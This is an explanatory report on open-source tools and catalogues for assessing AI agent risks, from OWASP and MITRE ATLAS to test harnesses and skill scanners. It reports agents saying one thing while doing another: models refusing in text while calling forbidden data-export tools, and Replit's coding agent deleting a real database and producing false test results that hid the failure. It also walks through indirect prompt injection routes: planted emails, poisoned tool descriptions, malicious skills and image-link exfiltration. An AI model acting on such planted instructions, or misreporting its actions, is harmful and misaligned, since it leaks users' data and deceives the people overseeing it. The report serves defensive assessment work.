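# Open-Source Tools for Assessing the Risks of AI Agents

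## What open tools for assessing AI agents consist of

An AI agent is a language model and the software around it, which together plan steps and act through tools such as email, files, a web browser or a command shell. Open-source tools for assessing agents are catalogues, test suites and programs that help people find out what harm an agent could do, or others could do through it. Their licences let anyone use and change them. The main ones come from large technology companies, a university, a government institute and two non-profits. Each covers part of an assessment, so an assessor has to combine several.

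Indirect prompt injection is the planting of an instruction in material an AI agent reads, to make the agent act for someone other than its user. For example, suppose an office assistant can read its user's mail, search the company's files and send mail. The user asks it to summarize the morning's messages, one of which, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find a confidential file and forward it to an outside address. The model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the user's request, and it may act on both. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls this agent hijacking, and lists emails, websites and code repositories as places where the instruction can be planted.

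### Why the reply is not enough to go on

One can assess a chatbot by reading what it writes, but assessing an agent also requires checking what it does. The office assistant, for example, might write a good summary after it has sent the file away.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how far a model's actions can differ from its words. The study gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and asked for data that the models should have withheld. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. The study scored whether the final text refused separately from whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call. All six models sometimes refused in the text and attempted a forbidden call in the same run. One replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it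 called the functions that fetch and export the protected records. Even when the standing instructions told the model to check authorisation before every tool call, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 attacked runs. The models date from around the start of 2026 and the data was fake, so the rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave in real use. The result still matters for choosing a test method, because a test that reads only the reply would have counted those 219 runs as safe.

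The same experiment shows why an assessment should cover permissions. In some runs, software between the model and its tools blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted those calls about as often as before, but personal data appeared in their replies 6 to 31 percentage points less often, depending on the model. Two agents can thus behave alike but differ considerably in what they leak. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from a non-profit foundation for software security, calls the underlying weakness a "confused deputy", an agent that has more privileges than the person steering it and uses them on that person's behalf, as when a stranger who cannot open a company's files steers an assistant that can.

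An agent's instructions and tools also affect its results. When Cartagena and Teixeira changed a few sentences of the standing instructions, the share of runs without a forbidden call moved by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and 57 for the least steady. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server provides a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each tool. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model treats this description as trusted context, so a hostile one can steer the agent before any email arrives. A result therefore applies to the particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions tested, and it may not hold if any of them changes.

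### From a threat to a report

Most of the open projects cover some part of the same process. An entry in a threat catalogue becomes a test case, a harness runs the test case and records a trace, a scorer evaluates the trace, and a report compiles the evaluations.

A threat catalogue is a structured list of ways an agent can cause or suffer harm, usually with an identifier for each entry. For the office assistant, the assessor might start from OWASP's entry on tool misuse. That entry is general and doesn't mention mailboxes or files, or explain how to tell whether this assistant has the problem.

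The test case sets out the starting state (an inbox of ordinary messages plus the planted one, and a folder with the confidential file), the user's request, and what counts as failure, which here is the file or its contents reaching the outside address. It should also state what counts as completing the task, here a summary that covers the ordinary messages. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises sending the attack by the route that untrusted material actually takes, through the same filters. Pasting the stranger's sentence into the chat window would not test that route.

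A harness is the software that runs an agent through test cases and records what the agent does. (Developers also use the word for the software around the model inside an agent, but here it always means the testing software.) For each run, the harness fills the mailbox, starts the agent, passes on the request and returns a result for every tool call. It repeats the run because a model's output varies between attempts. OWASP recommends testing with the live system's model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration. This is good advice but hard to follow exactly, because a test with a real mailbox could send out a real secret. Testers therefore usually simulate the mailbox, and the assessor then has to check environment fidelity, meaning how closely the test surroundings resemble those in which the agent will work.

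Each run produces a trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. In a bad run, the office assistant's trace would show it listing the inbox, opening the stranger's message, searching the files, sending one email with an attachment, and writing the summary. Other projects call a trace a transcript or trajectory. Anthropic uses "transcript", and uses "grader" for what this report calls a scorer.

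The scorer is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether a run was safe or successful. A few lines of code can check the simulated outbox for the stolen file. A scorer that searched the final reply for the file's contents would pass the bad run, which is why OWASP prefers checking the downstream effect to scanning the model's output. The quality of the summary is harder to judge, and many projects use another model for this. Some runs also require a judgment about what counts as safe. For example, whoever writes the scorer has to decide whether a run was safe if the assistant found the confidential file and then stopped, and two test suites can score that run differently.

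Suppose the harness makes twenty attacked runs, and the agent leaks the file in three and writes a sound summary in eighteen. The report then gives an attack success rate of 15 percent (the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal was reached) and a utility of 90 percent (the share of legitimate tasks completed). With only twenty runs, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from about 3 to 38 percent.

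Utility has to be reported alongside safety because an assistant that never opens its mail cannot be hijacked by it. In Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral condition, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, against 21 to 33 percent for the other five models, but it made no tool calls at all in 74 percent of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls between 11 and 24 percent of the time.

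A report should include more than rates. OWASP asks for the steps to reproduce each finding and an explicit list of untested threats. Yang and colleagues write that each finding in Tencent's tool includes a type, a severity, supporting evidence and a suggested remedy.

### Who supplies which link

The catalogues come from the two non-profit bodies. OWASP publishes its catalogue of agent threats under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone reuse it, even for profit, if they credit OWASP and share any adapted version on the same terms. For threats that are not specific to agents, OWASP refers readers to other lists, including ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE.

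The software carries either the MIT or the Apache 2.0 licence. Both are permissive licences that let anyone use, alter and resell the code as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. The information in the table comes from the projects' own pages, except for the licences of PyRIT and AgentDojo, which come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison that took its data from GitHub on 9 November 2026.

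| Project | Main link in the chain | Maintainer | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) | Scanner: looks for flaws in the software, tools and settings around an agent | Tencent Zhuque Lab | Apache 2.0 |
| garak | Attack tool: sends prompts designed to cause failures and checks the responses | NVIDIA, with outside contributors | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT | Attack tool: a framework for scripting attacks, including long conversations | Microsoft | MIT |
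| Promptfoo | Attack tool, also for routine tests of an application | OpenAI | MIT |
| Inspect | Harness | UK AI Security Institute | MIT |
| AgentDojo | Benchmark: a fixed set of tasks and attacks in simulated workplaces | ETH Zurich | MIT |

The categories overlap. Tencent's *A.I.G* also attacks running agents and tests models against jailbreaks. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* contains its own small harnesses and scorers. It tags each probe, its word for a group of attack prompts, with the entries it covers from OWASP's list and other schemes, so users can sort results by threat. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, including AgentDojo. The UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* page explains that the benchmark provides the cases and the harness runs them. A team assessing the office assistant could scan the mail tool's MCP server with A.I.G, write the forwarded-file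 case for Inspect, and use PyRIT to look for more effective wordings of the stranger's email.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses run agents. The project's page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, still open source and under the MIT licence. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it would keep supporting models from many providers. People use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals, so the new owner has a stake in the results. The licence offers some protection because anyone can read the attacks and the scoring code, and can continue from a copy if the project gets worse, but it does not oblige OpenAI to keep writing good tests.

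### What "open" covers, and what it costs

A project can publish all of its code, test data, scoring rules and results, or only some of them. All six tools in the table publish their code. Tencent also keeps A.I.G's detection rules and jailbreak datasets in the public repository, where outsiders can propose additions, though it runs a separate "Pro" version by invitation only.

Scoring rules are often not fully open. When a scorer uses a commercial model as the judge, readers can see the model's instructions but cannot examine the model itself, and a vendor update may change the verdicts. Cartagena and Teixeira avoided this by scoring with fixed rules. They then used a model to check a subset of the text scores, and its results matched theirs 97.1 percent of the time.

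Results are the least open part. A company that runs an open tool on its own machines owes nobody a look at the report.

Outsiders can inspect the parts of a tool that are open. Yang and colleagues report that 87 of A.I.G's 1,443 vulnerability rules flag a component whatever version is running, and anyone who doubts a warning can check the rule file to see whether it came from one of these. Outsiders can also rerun tests, often cheaply. Cartagena and Teixeira paid model providers about $120 for their whole experiment of about 17,500 runs. Outsiders can adapt tests too. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, extended AgentDojo for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, and a company could extend it with its own mail rules and file names.

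However, a published test becomes less useful over time. Its text can end up in the training data of later models, which are then tested on cases they have in effect seen before. Developers can also adjust instructions and filters until the known attacks fail. A filter that caught the exact wording of the stranger's email would reduce the office assistant's attack success rate to zero, but a stranger who worded the request differently might still get the file. CAISI concluded from its own hijacking experiments that evaluations have to adapt because new systems learn to handle known attacks.

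That conflicts with the purpose of a benchmark, which has to stay the same if this year's scores are to be comparable with last year's. According to Agent Security Index, AgentDojo's most recent release dates from October 2025. Assessors can hold some cases back, but then everyone else has to take those cases on trust. Attackers can read whatever is public, and OWASP tells testers to assume that they have, so a good score on public attacks is best read as a minimum.

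No single method provides every kind of evidence. Catalogues of expert judgement list what could go wrong with an agent like the office assistant. Inspecting its settings shows whether it has the access that the theft would require. Controlled tests measure how often it forwards the file under stated conditions, and adversarial search tests whether a persistent attacker can find a wording that works. Incident records show whether this has already happened to someone, and logs show what this particular assistant has done.

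## Threat catalogues built on expert judgement

Some entries in a threat catalogue are based on attacks that happened, some on laboratory demonstrations and some on specialists' reasoning alone. The specialists also choose how to sort the entries, which affects what an assessor thinks to look for. The theft of the confidential file through the office assistant fits into all the main catalogues, but each draws attention to a different part of it.

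### Sorting by the parts of an agent

OWASP derived its catalogue from a reference architecture, a generic plan of an agent's parts. The plan shows an application, one or more models, the tools and services they call, and stores for long-term memory and reference documents. A second plan, for systems with several agents, adds the messages between them. Version 1.1, from December 2025, contains 17 threats (T1 to T17), each with a description, a few scenarios and suggested defences.

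Few agents face all 17 threats, so OWASP provides a sequence of six questions to identify the relevant ones. Each "yes" adds a group of threats. The last column of the table applies the questions to the office assistant.

| Question | Threats that a "yes" brings in | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour, T8 untraceable actions | Yes |
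| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucinations | Depends on the product |
| Does it act through tools? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T16 abuse of agent protocols, T17 supply chain compromise | Yes |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing | Yes |
| Does it need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelming the human reviewer, T15 manipulating the user | Yes |
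| Does it consist of several interacting agents? | T12 poisoned messages between agents, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | No |

The path leaves 14 of the 17 threats for an assistant with a memory, so it does little to narrow the search for an ordinary agent. In its own example, OWASP lists 11 threats for an "enterprise copilot" connected to a user's mail, files and calendar. OWASP used judgement to narrow this list further, leaving out resource overload, cascading hallucinations and the overwhelmed reviewer without explanation.

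The copilot example also shows how much the entries overlap. Under T2, an injected instruction makes the copilot search for sensitive information and send it out in a calendar invitation. Under T6, the user asks for an ordinary summary of an inbox that contains the attacker's instructions. Under T7, the copilot emails data to the attacker while giving the user a proper summary. The three entries describe nearly the same theft, but the suggested repairs differ: checks on tool calls, a second model that watches for changes of goal, and human confirmation of risky actions. Seeing all three helps an assessor, but people can't count cases by entry number until they agree on where a case like this belongs.

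OWASP's catalogue is inconsistent in places. The main table defines T7 as a threat that arises "without direct malicious input", but the copilot example for T7 begins with an injected instruction. Version 1.1 lists supply chain compromise as T17 but still includes a passage explaining why the subject needs no new entry.

### Ten numbered headings

OWASP released version 1.1 alongside a shorter, numbered list for teams deciding where to start. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduce the list's ten entries and name an incident for six of them.

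| Entry | Incident named |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | None |
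| ASI08 Cascading failures | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Replit |

The office assistant's theft falls under ASI01, the first entry, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate with hidden prompts that make copilots leak data. The shorter list loses some detail because it has no separate headings for resource overload (T4 in the longer catalogue) or untraceable actions (T8).

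Hundreds of people contributed to the list. The review board included staff from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft's AI red team and Amazon Web Services. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe this review but don't say how they ordered the entries, so the numbering is not evidence that goal hijacking is more common or more damaging than tool misuse.

OWASP also writes that the ten entries are "not theoretical risks", but the incidents behind them differ in how much harm they did. In the Amazon Q case, an attacker planted an instruction to wipe the user's system in the code of Amazon's programming assistant, and Amazon unknowingly sent it to thousands of developers. By OWASP's account, the instruction failed to work as intended, so the case was mostly a narrow escape. Replit's coding agent, by contrast, did actual harm when it deleted a real database, and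 it produced false test results that hid the failure.

The two OWASP documents also classify these incidents differently, although they were released together. The top ten uses Amazon Q as its example of tool misuse and Replit as its example of a rogue agent, while the longer catalogue puts both under supply chain compromise. That category is reasonable for Amazon Q, since the attack came through the product's own update. It is odd for Replit, because OWASP blames that incident on poor separation of test and production systems, tools without a sandbox and unchecked prompts. A count of incidents by OWASP category therefore means little without the rules used to classify them.

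### Following the attacker

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is organised by the stages of an attack. Its tactics are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as stealing data, and its techniques are ways to achieve them. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for attacking agents that MITRE added in September 2025 with Zenity, a security company.

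In ATLAS's terms, the office assistant's theft has three steps. The stranger's email is a prompt injection. The search for the file comes under "Data from AI Services", which has a sub-technique for agents' tools, and the outgoing message is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". A defender has a chance to stop or notice the theft at each step. But ATLAS covers only adversaries, so it leaves out cases where the assistant mails the same file to the wrong person without being attacked.

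MITRE publishes ATLAS as data as well as a website. According to the project's own description, reproduced on the software index ecosyste.ms, a single file, ATLAS.yaml, holds everything in a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. The file starts with an identifier, a name and a version number, followed by the matrix, with its lists of tactics, techniques and mitigations, and then the case studies. MITRE also supplies schemas, which formally describe the fields a file must contain, and the ATLAS website uses one to check case studies that outsiders upload. The data also comes in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information.

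With a machine-readable catalogue, a few lines of Python can load every technique, compare the list with the labels on a team's test cases, and print the techniques that no test covers. A team working from a PDF has to make this comparison by eye. When a new version of the catalogue appears, the team can rerun the script to find what its test plan now lacks.

Since version 5.0.0, the file has also contained a maturity field, which gives the level of evidence behind a technique. MITRE defines three levels:

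- **Feasible:** somebody has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by testers) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

OWASP's longer catalogue doesn't clearly mark which of its scenarios for T7 (misaligned and deceptive behaviours) really happened. They include a story about a military drone, introduced with the word "reportedly", alongside made-up cases in the same format.

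The maturity field shows whether anyone has used a technique against a real target, but not how often. One incident is enough for "realized", so a technique that criminals use every day gets the same label as one they tried once. A lower label may only mean that victims did not notice the attack or did not tell anyone. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a website filter that lets users set priorities by maturity. An assessor who used it to hide everything below "realized" would hide attacks that testers have already carried out on realistic systems.

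The catalogue is growing fast. Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the corresponding totals for version 5.1.0, from November 2025, as 16, 84, 56, 32 and 42. The rise from 66 to 84 techniques in about two months reflects how much contributors added, not how many new techniques attackers had learned. Vectra AI also reports additions in version 5.4.0, from February 2026, but LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the November totals for that version, so one of the two companies is probably mistaken. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, and that the phase of work ending in April 2026 contributed at least 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 20 case studies. Totals are best taken from the file, together with the version number.

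### Capabilities and grids

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, starts from what an agent can do. It links capabilities to risks and risks to controls. For the office assistant, the relevant capabilities are reading mail from outside, searching files and sending mail. A control on sending might be to ask the user before any message goes to a new address. This approach suits a team that is still designing its agent, because leaving out a capability also removes its risks. But a team that reviews capabilities one at a time could miss the theft, because it requires all three together and each looks harmless alone.

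Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, object that many catalogues mix causes and results in a single list. "Indirect prompt injection" is a way in, for example, while "system damage" is a result, and one attack can involve both. They use a grid instead. Its five rows are the ways that risk enters: the user's own requests, untrusted outside content, compromised tools or add-on skills, contaminated memory, and the agent's own failures with no attacker involved. Its seven columns are the kinds of impact:

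- damage to the local system
- loss of data
- contamination of memory or other stored state
- loss of control over privileges
- network attack
- abuse of business services
- financial harm

The office assistant's theft belongs in the row for outside content and the column for loss of data. If the stranger's email had instead changed the payee of a bank transfer, the case would be in the same row but a different column. If the assistant had picked the wrong attachment by itself, the case would be in a different row. The grid therefore covers accidents like this one, which ATLAS leaves out, and testers can use empty cells to find gaps in their test plan.

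Memory appears on both axes because, as Li and colleagues explain, contaminated memory can be both the result of an attack and the way in for a later one. For example, a stranger's email might make the assistant store a false rule, which the assistant obeys a week later by leaking a file. Splitting this long attack into two test cases, one for storing the rule and one for obeying it, makes it easier to test, but a tester who runs only the second assumes that the first would have worked.

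Li and colleagues built 496 basic test tasks from the grid. Of these, 181 cover outside content, 110 compromised skills, 104 contaminated memory, 55 the agent's own failures and 46 direct requests. They state that they do not claim the cells are equally common or equally feasible. Outside content's 36 percent share of the tasks reflects only what they decided to build, though a reader could easily mistake it for a share of the danger.

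A grid of this kind records how an attack begins and ends, but not what happens in between. It therefore puts an assistant that can write to anyone in the same cell as one that can write only to colleagues. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) uses a looser scheme, in which a threat can carry several labels on each of four dimensions: the parts of the system it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates, and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tried it. A missing label on the last dimension means only that no published test exists for that kind of agent, not that such agents are safe from the threat. Unlike ATLAS, the scheme does not show the sequence of an attack, because its labels have no order.

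### From a catalogue to one system

None of these schemes lets a company assess how much risk its own assistant poses. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for this, adapted from NIST's guide to risk assessment, and demonstrates it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In the example, a lone developer runs an online booking service, instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram, and lets it answer customers' emails. The agent can run shell commands and reach the live customer database. Its sandbox, which would isolate those commands from the rest of the machine and the network, is off, which is the default.

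The analysts begin by drawing a diagram of how data moves through the system and marking the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. From the diagram they identify seven assets, including the developer's passwords and keys, the database and the customers.

Next, the analysts ask the owner to rate the impact of each asset losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. This produces nine scenarios, eight of them with a high impact. The analysts also decide who or what could plausibly cause each scenario. For OpenClaw, they identify a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents.

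The analysts then draw an attack tree for a scenario. Suppose a malicious customer wants other customers' records. The theft is at the root, with two objectives below it that must both succeed: manipulating the model and getting the data out. Techniques go below the objectives, and the analysts consult OWASP, ATLAS and other catalogues only at this level. Finally, they look for concrete routes in this system. The attacker gets in through a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent can then send the records out with a network command, email them, or put them in the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically.

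In the last step, scoring, the analysts judge whether the attacker has the skill for each route and how likely that route is to get past the existing controls. A lookup table combines these judgements into a likelihood. An objective's likelihood is that of its easiest route, because an attacker would choose that one. The scenario's likelihood is that of its harder objective, because the attacker needs to achieve both. Another table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact into a score from 1 to 9.

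The customer's theft scores 9. Turning on a sandbox without network access leaves the score at 9, because the sandbox blocks the network command but email and the image link work from outside it. The score falls to 3 only when the developer both restricts the addresses the agent can write to and strips suspicious links from its replies. Even then, the hidden instructions are as likely to work as before, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

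The office assistant has the same structure, and the example suggests checking whether its chat window loads images automatically. If it does, the file's contents could still leak that way, even though a list of approved recipients would stop the assistant from forwarding the file.

The fall from 9 to 3 also depends on the analysts' judgement that getting the data out is a moderate challenge for this customer. If they had rated it easy, then by Van hamme and colleagues' tables the same controls would leave the likelihood at moderate instead of low, and the score at 6. A different analyst could defend that score, because the paper describes the whole attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions.

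Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods are expert judgement. They keep the scales coarse and record a rating at each point of the tree so that others can check it, and they suggest that attack tests or logs could improve the ratings. The scores are best read as an order of priority, since a 9 is not three times as probable or three times as damaging as a 3. The tree may be more useful than the scores, because a reader who disagrees with the number can still use the tree to see why the sandbox did not help.

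One of the nine scenarios needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the condition "unpaid", and customers who have paid lose their bookings too. This scenario scores 6, or 3 if the agent can only read the database. Read-only access would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked, which the score does not take into account. Another control in the paper, human confirmation before a change takes effect, would still let the agent cancel bookings but would take up the developer's time.

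### Which catalogue covers the most

MATRA's trees are only as complete as the analysts' knowledge and the catalogues they consult, so it would help to know which catalogue has the fewest gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories. OWASP's agent security work had the highest coverage, at 65.3 percent.

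The threats came mainly from a language model. Nguyen and colleagues first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then prompted a model to look for threats in each component and explain how each differs from the known risks of single models, which yielded about 1,700 candidates. According to the abstract, "domain experts" validated the threats, but the method section describes one reviewer, a professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI, who checked whether the threats were plausible, within scope and distinct.

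A model can be a good source of ideas for threats, and its list may well include some that a committee would miss, but using that list to score frameworks is a problem. A percentage gives every item equal weight, so the result depends on how finely the model happened to divide each subject. The published list contains near-repeats. One entry describes how averages across many agents can hide a single misbehaving agent. Others repeat the point for Grafana, a program for monitoring dashboards, and MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments, and another repeats it in general terms. Such items also favour frameworks that go into technical detail over those that state a general principle. The model was prompted for threats specific to multi-agent systems, so the score is a poor guide for someone with a single office assistant.

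The scale is also coarse. Each framework gets a score of 1, 2 or 3 for each threat, and a score of 2 or more counts as coverage. OWASP covers 126 of the 193 threats (65.3 percent), but it scored 3 on only 28 of them (14.5 percent of all threats) and 2 on the other 98. On these figures, its average score is about 1.8, below the minimum of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues say they would expect.

The abstract also states that no framework achieves "majority coverage of any single category". This cannot be true if coverage is measured the same way as for the 65.3 percent figure. If OWASP covered at most half of the threats in each of the nine categories, it would cover at most half of all 193, but it covers 126. Both statements can hold if "majority coverage" requires the top score, which OWASP rarely received, but the abstract does not define the term. The 65.3 percent is therefore best read as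 the share of one AI-written list that OWASP's work addresses at least in part.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) rates several frameworks on multi-agent systems and tools, giving ATLAS a "No", OWASP a "Partial" and Cisco's own framework a "Yes". Yet Nguyen and colleagues name the exploitation of trust between agents as one of ATLAS's strongest areas, even though they describe its spring 2025 release, which predates MITRE's addition of the new agent techniques. Cisco published its "No" three months after that addition. Cisco also has an obvious interest in the outcome. A comparison would be more convincing if several people scored the frameworks independently and reported how often they agreed.

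### Why a catalogue gives no rates

Calculating a rate requires knowing how often something happened and how often it could have happened. For the office assistant, these might be the number of thefts by email in a year and the number of strangers' emails that such assistants read. A catalogue contains neither number, because it has one entry for each type of attack, however often the attack has happened, and no record of the agents that read hostile emails without incident.

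OWASP has added incidents to its entries, but these don't show how common each threat is. Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose them to illustrate the headings, so they can show only that a threat is possible. The number of entries doesn't measure harm either. Six of the 17 threats in OWASP's longer catalogue come under the question about tools, but it doesn't follow that tools cause a third of the harm.

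A catalogue is still useful for widening a search. An assessor who thinks of the office assistant's problem as "email" may test only email. OWASP's copilot example adds a calendar invitation that carries the data out, a summary that replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and a planted memory that leaks data every time the user returns. The assessor can then check whether this assistant can send invitations, handle invoices or keep a memory.

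## Inspecting an agent's tools and settings without running it

An assessor can learn much of what an agent can do by reading its files. This is called static inspection, and a scanner usually does it before the agent runs. For the office assistant, the files include the descriptions and code of its mail and file-search tools, the permissions the company gave it, and the list of outside software it depends on. The scanner looks for known weaknesses and suspicious text, such as an instruction to the model hidden in a tool's description.

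Scanners also check add-on skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, and sometimes scripts that the agent runs with its own privileges. People share skills on public hubs such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarizing spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". This skill can steal data without containing any code, so a scanner has to analyze what the instructions mean to catch it.

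### From source code to a finding

The company could check the office assistant's mail server with A.I.G, Tencent's scanner. According to Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard*, it can enter the web address of the server's code or upload an archive, without running the server.

A language model then audits the code in three stages, described in a technical report by Yang, Zheng and colleagues. First, the model works out what the project does. Second, it looks for flaws, using tools that open files and search them for patterns. It repeatedly chooses what to read next and reads it, until it finishes or reaches a step limit. With the mail server, it might start at the function that sends messages and trace the recipient's address back to see whether the code checks it. Third, the model reviews its findings and drops those it classifies as false alarms.

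This audit's rules describe weaknesses in ordinary language, and the model judges whether the code fits them. These rules can cover problems that no fixed pattern expresses, such as a tool whose description doesn't match its code. But a prompt injection, such as a comment in the code stating that a security team has already approved it, can mislead the model. Tencent lists protection against such attacks among its changes for May 2026.

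For known flaws in common AI software, A.I.G uses fixed rules. This part of the tool contacts a running service over the network, but it doesn't give the agent any task. One rule recognizes Dify, a platform for building agents, by the title or icon of its web page. A second request obtains the version number, which the scanner compares with published security advisories. Yang, Zheng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of result:

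- **Verified:** the scanner has retrieved something that should be private, such as an agent's configuration file, and checked its contents.
- **Version-based:** the version falls within the range that an advisory lists as vulnerable.
- **Inferred:** the scanner has only recognized the software.

If the scanner can't read the version, it reports the advisory anyway, which reduces misses but adds false alarms.

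For the mail server, A.I.G might report a high-severity data leakage finding, quote the lines of code that accept any recipient, and recommend a list of approved addresses. It also calculates a safety score by subtracting points from 100 for each finding, but it doesn't define a passing score. In their tests, Yang, Ying and colleagues treated a score of 60 or less as a reason to block a skill. One high-severity finding or two medium ones can lower the score that far.

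### A catalogue for skills

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* is a catalogue for this kind of check. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that OWASP treats skills separately because a skill determines what an agent does with its tools, not just which tools it has. The project offers a ten-question self-assessment and advises users to supplement it with a professional review. The answers come from whoever fills in the form, so they can guide an inspection but can't replace it.

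Koc and colleagues drew on OWASP's lists for language-model applications, agents and skills to group a scanner's findings under six headings of their own, including excessive privilege, unsafe execution and exposure of sensitive data. These headings are not official OWASP labels. Cankurt (2026) reports in *AI-Infra-Guard* that A.I.G's skill scanner uses a different scheme of nine categories. A team that combines results from several scanners therefore needs a crosswalk, a table that matches one scheme's categories to another's.

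### What large scans found

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,121 public MCP servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025 and scanned them. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, uses language models to propose ways an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, then filters the proposals with fixed checks. It also looks for chains of tools that an attacker could exploit. In one server, for example, a tool refused dangerous commands, but an attacker could use a second tool to write such a command into a script and then have the first tool run the script.

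The scan produced 27,123 reports, 31 percent of them about chains. Zha and colleagues then drew a random sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 reports on them on an isolated machine. They succeeded with 124, or 83 percent. Some of the other 26 may also be real but needed a login or an outside service that the analysts lacked. The 83 percent rate may not hold for the whole scan, because servers with at least 50 tools accounted for 31 percent of all chain reports but none of those in the sample.

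The largest comparison of skill scanners found little agreement about which skills to flag. Koc and colleagues collected the results of three scanners for 67,453 skills on ClawHub as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 7.8 percent. A set of pattern rules flagged 6.6 percent. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model to judge instructions and declared capabilities, flagged 48.7 percent. Overall, 52.8 percent of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 0.69 percent were flagged by all three.

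The scanners look for different things. ClawHub's automated review rated 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Koc and colleagues write that a SkillSpector flag often means that a skill could do a lot of damage, not that anyone has abused it. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are partly assessing their own products. They released no human-checked labels with the data, so readers can't tell from it how many flags were correct.

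Other scans report very different shares. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) flagged 26.1 percent of its skills as having patterns that warrant review, but its researchers ran none of them. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) flagged only 43 of 1,587 skills, or 2.7 percent. Three outside analysts rated the 59 findings in those skills. The confirmed findings amounted to 41 distinct vulnerabilities, and the researchers built a working attack for each. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each scanner counts as a problem, so a headline such as "a quarter of skills are vulnerable" means little without the scanner's definition.

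### False alarms and misses

Yang, Ying and colleagues measured both kinds of error by running six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows each scanner's results in the setting where it scored best overall, excluding skills on which it crashed.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
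| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's A.I.G | GPT-5.4 as auditor | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 as auditor | 93.0% | 6.3% |

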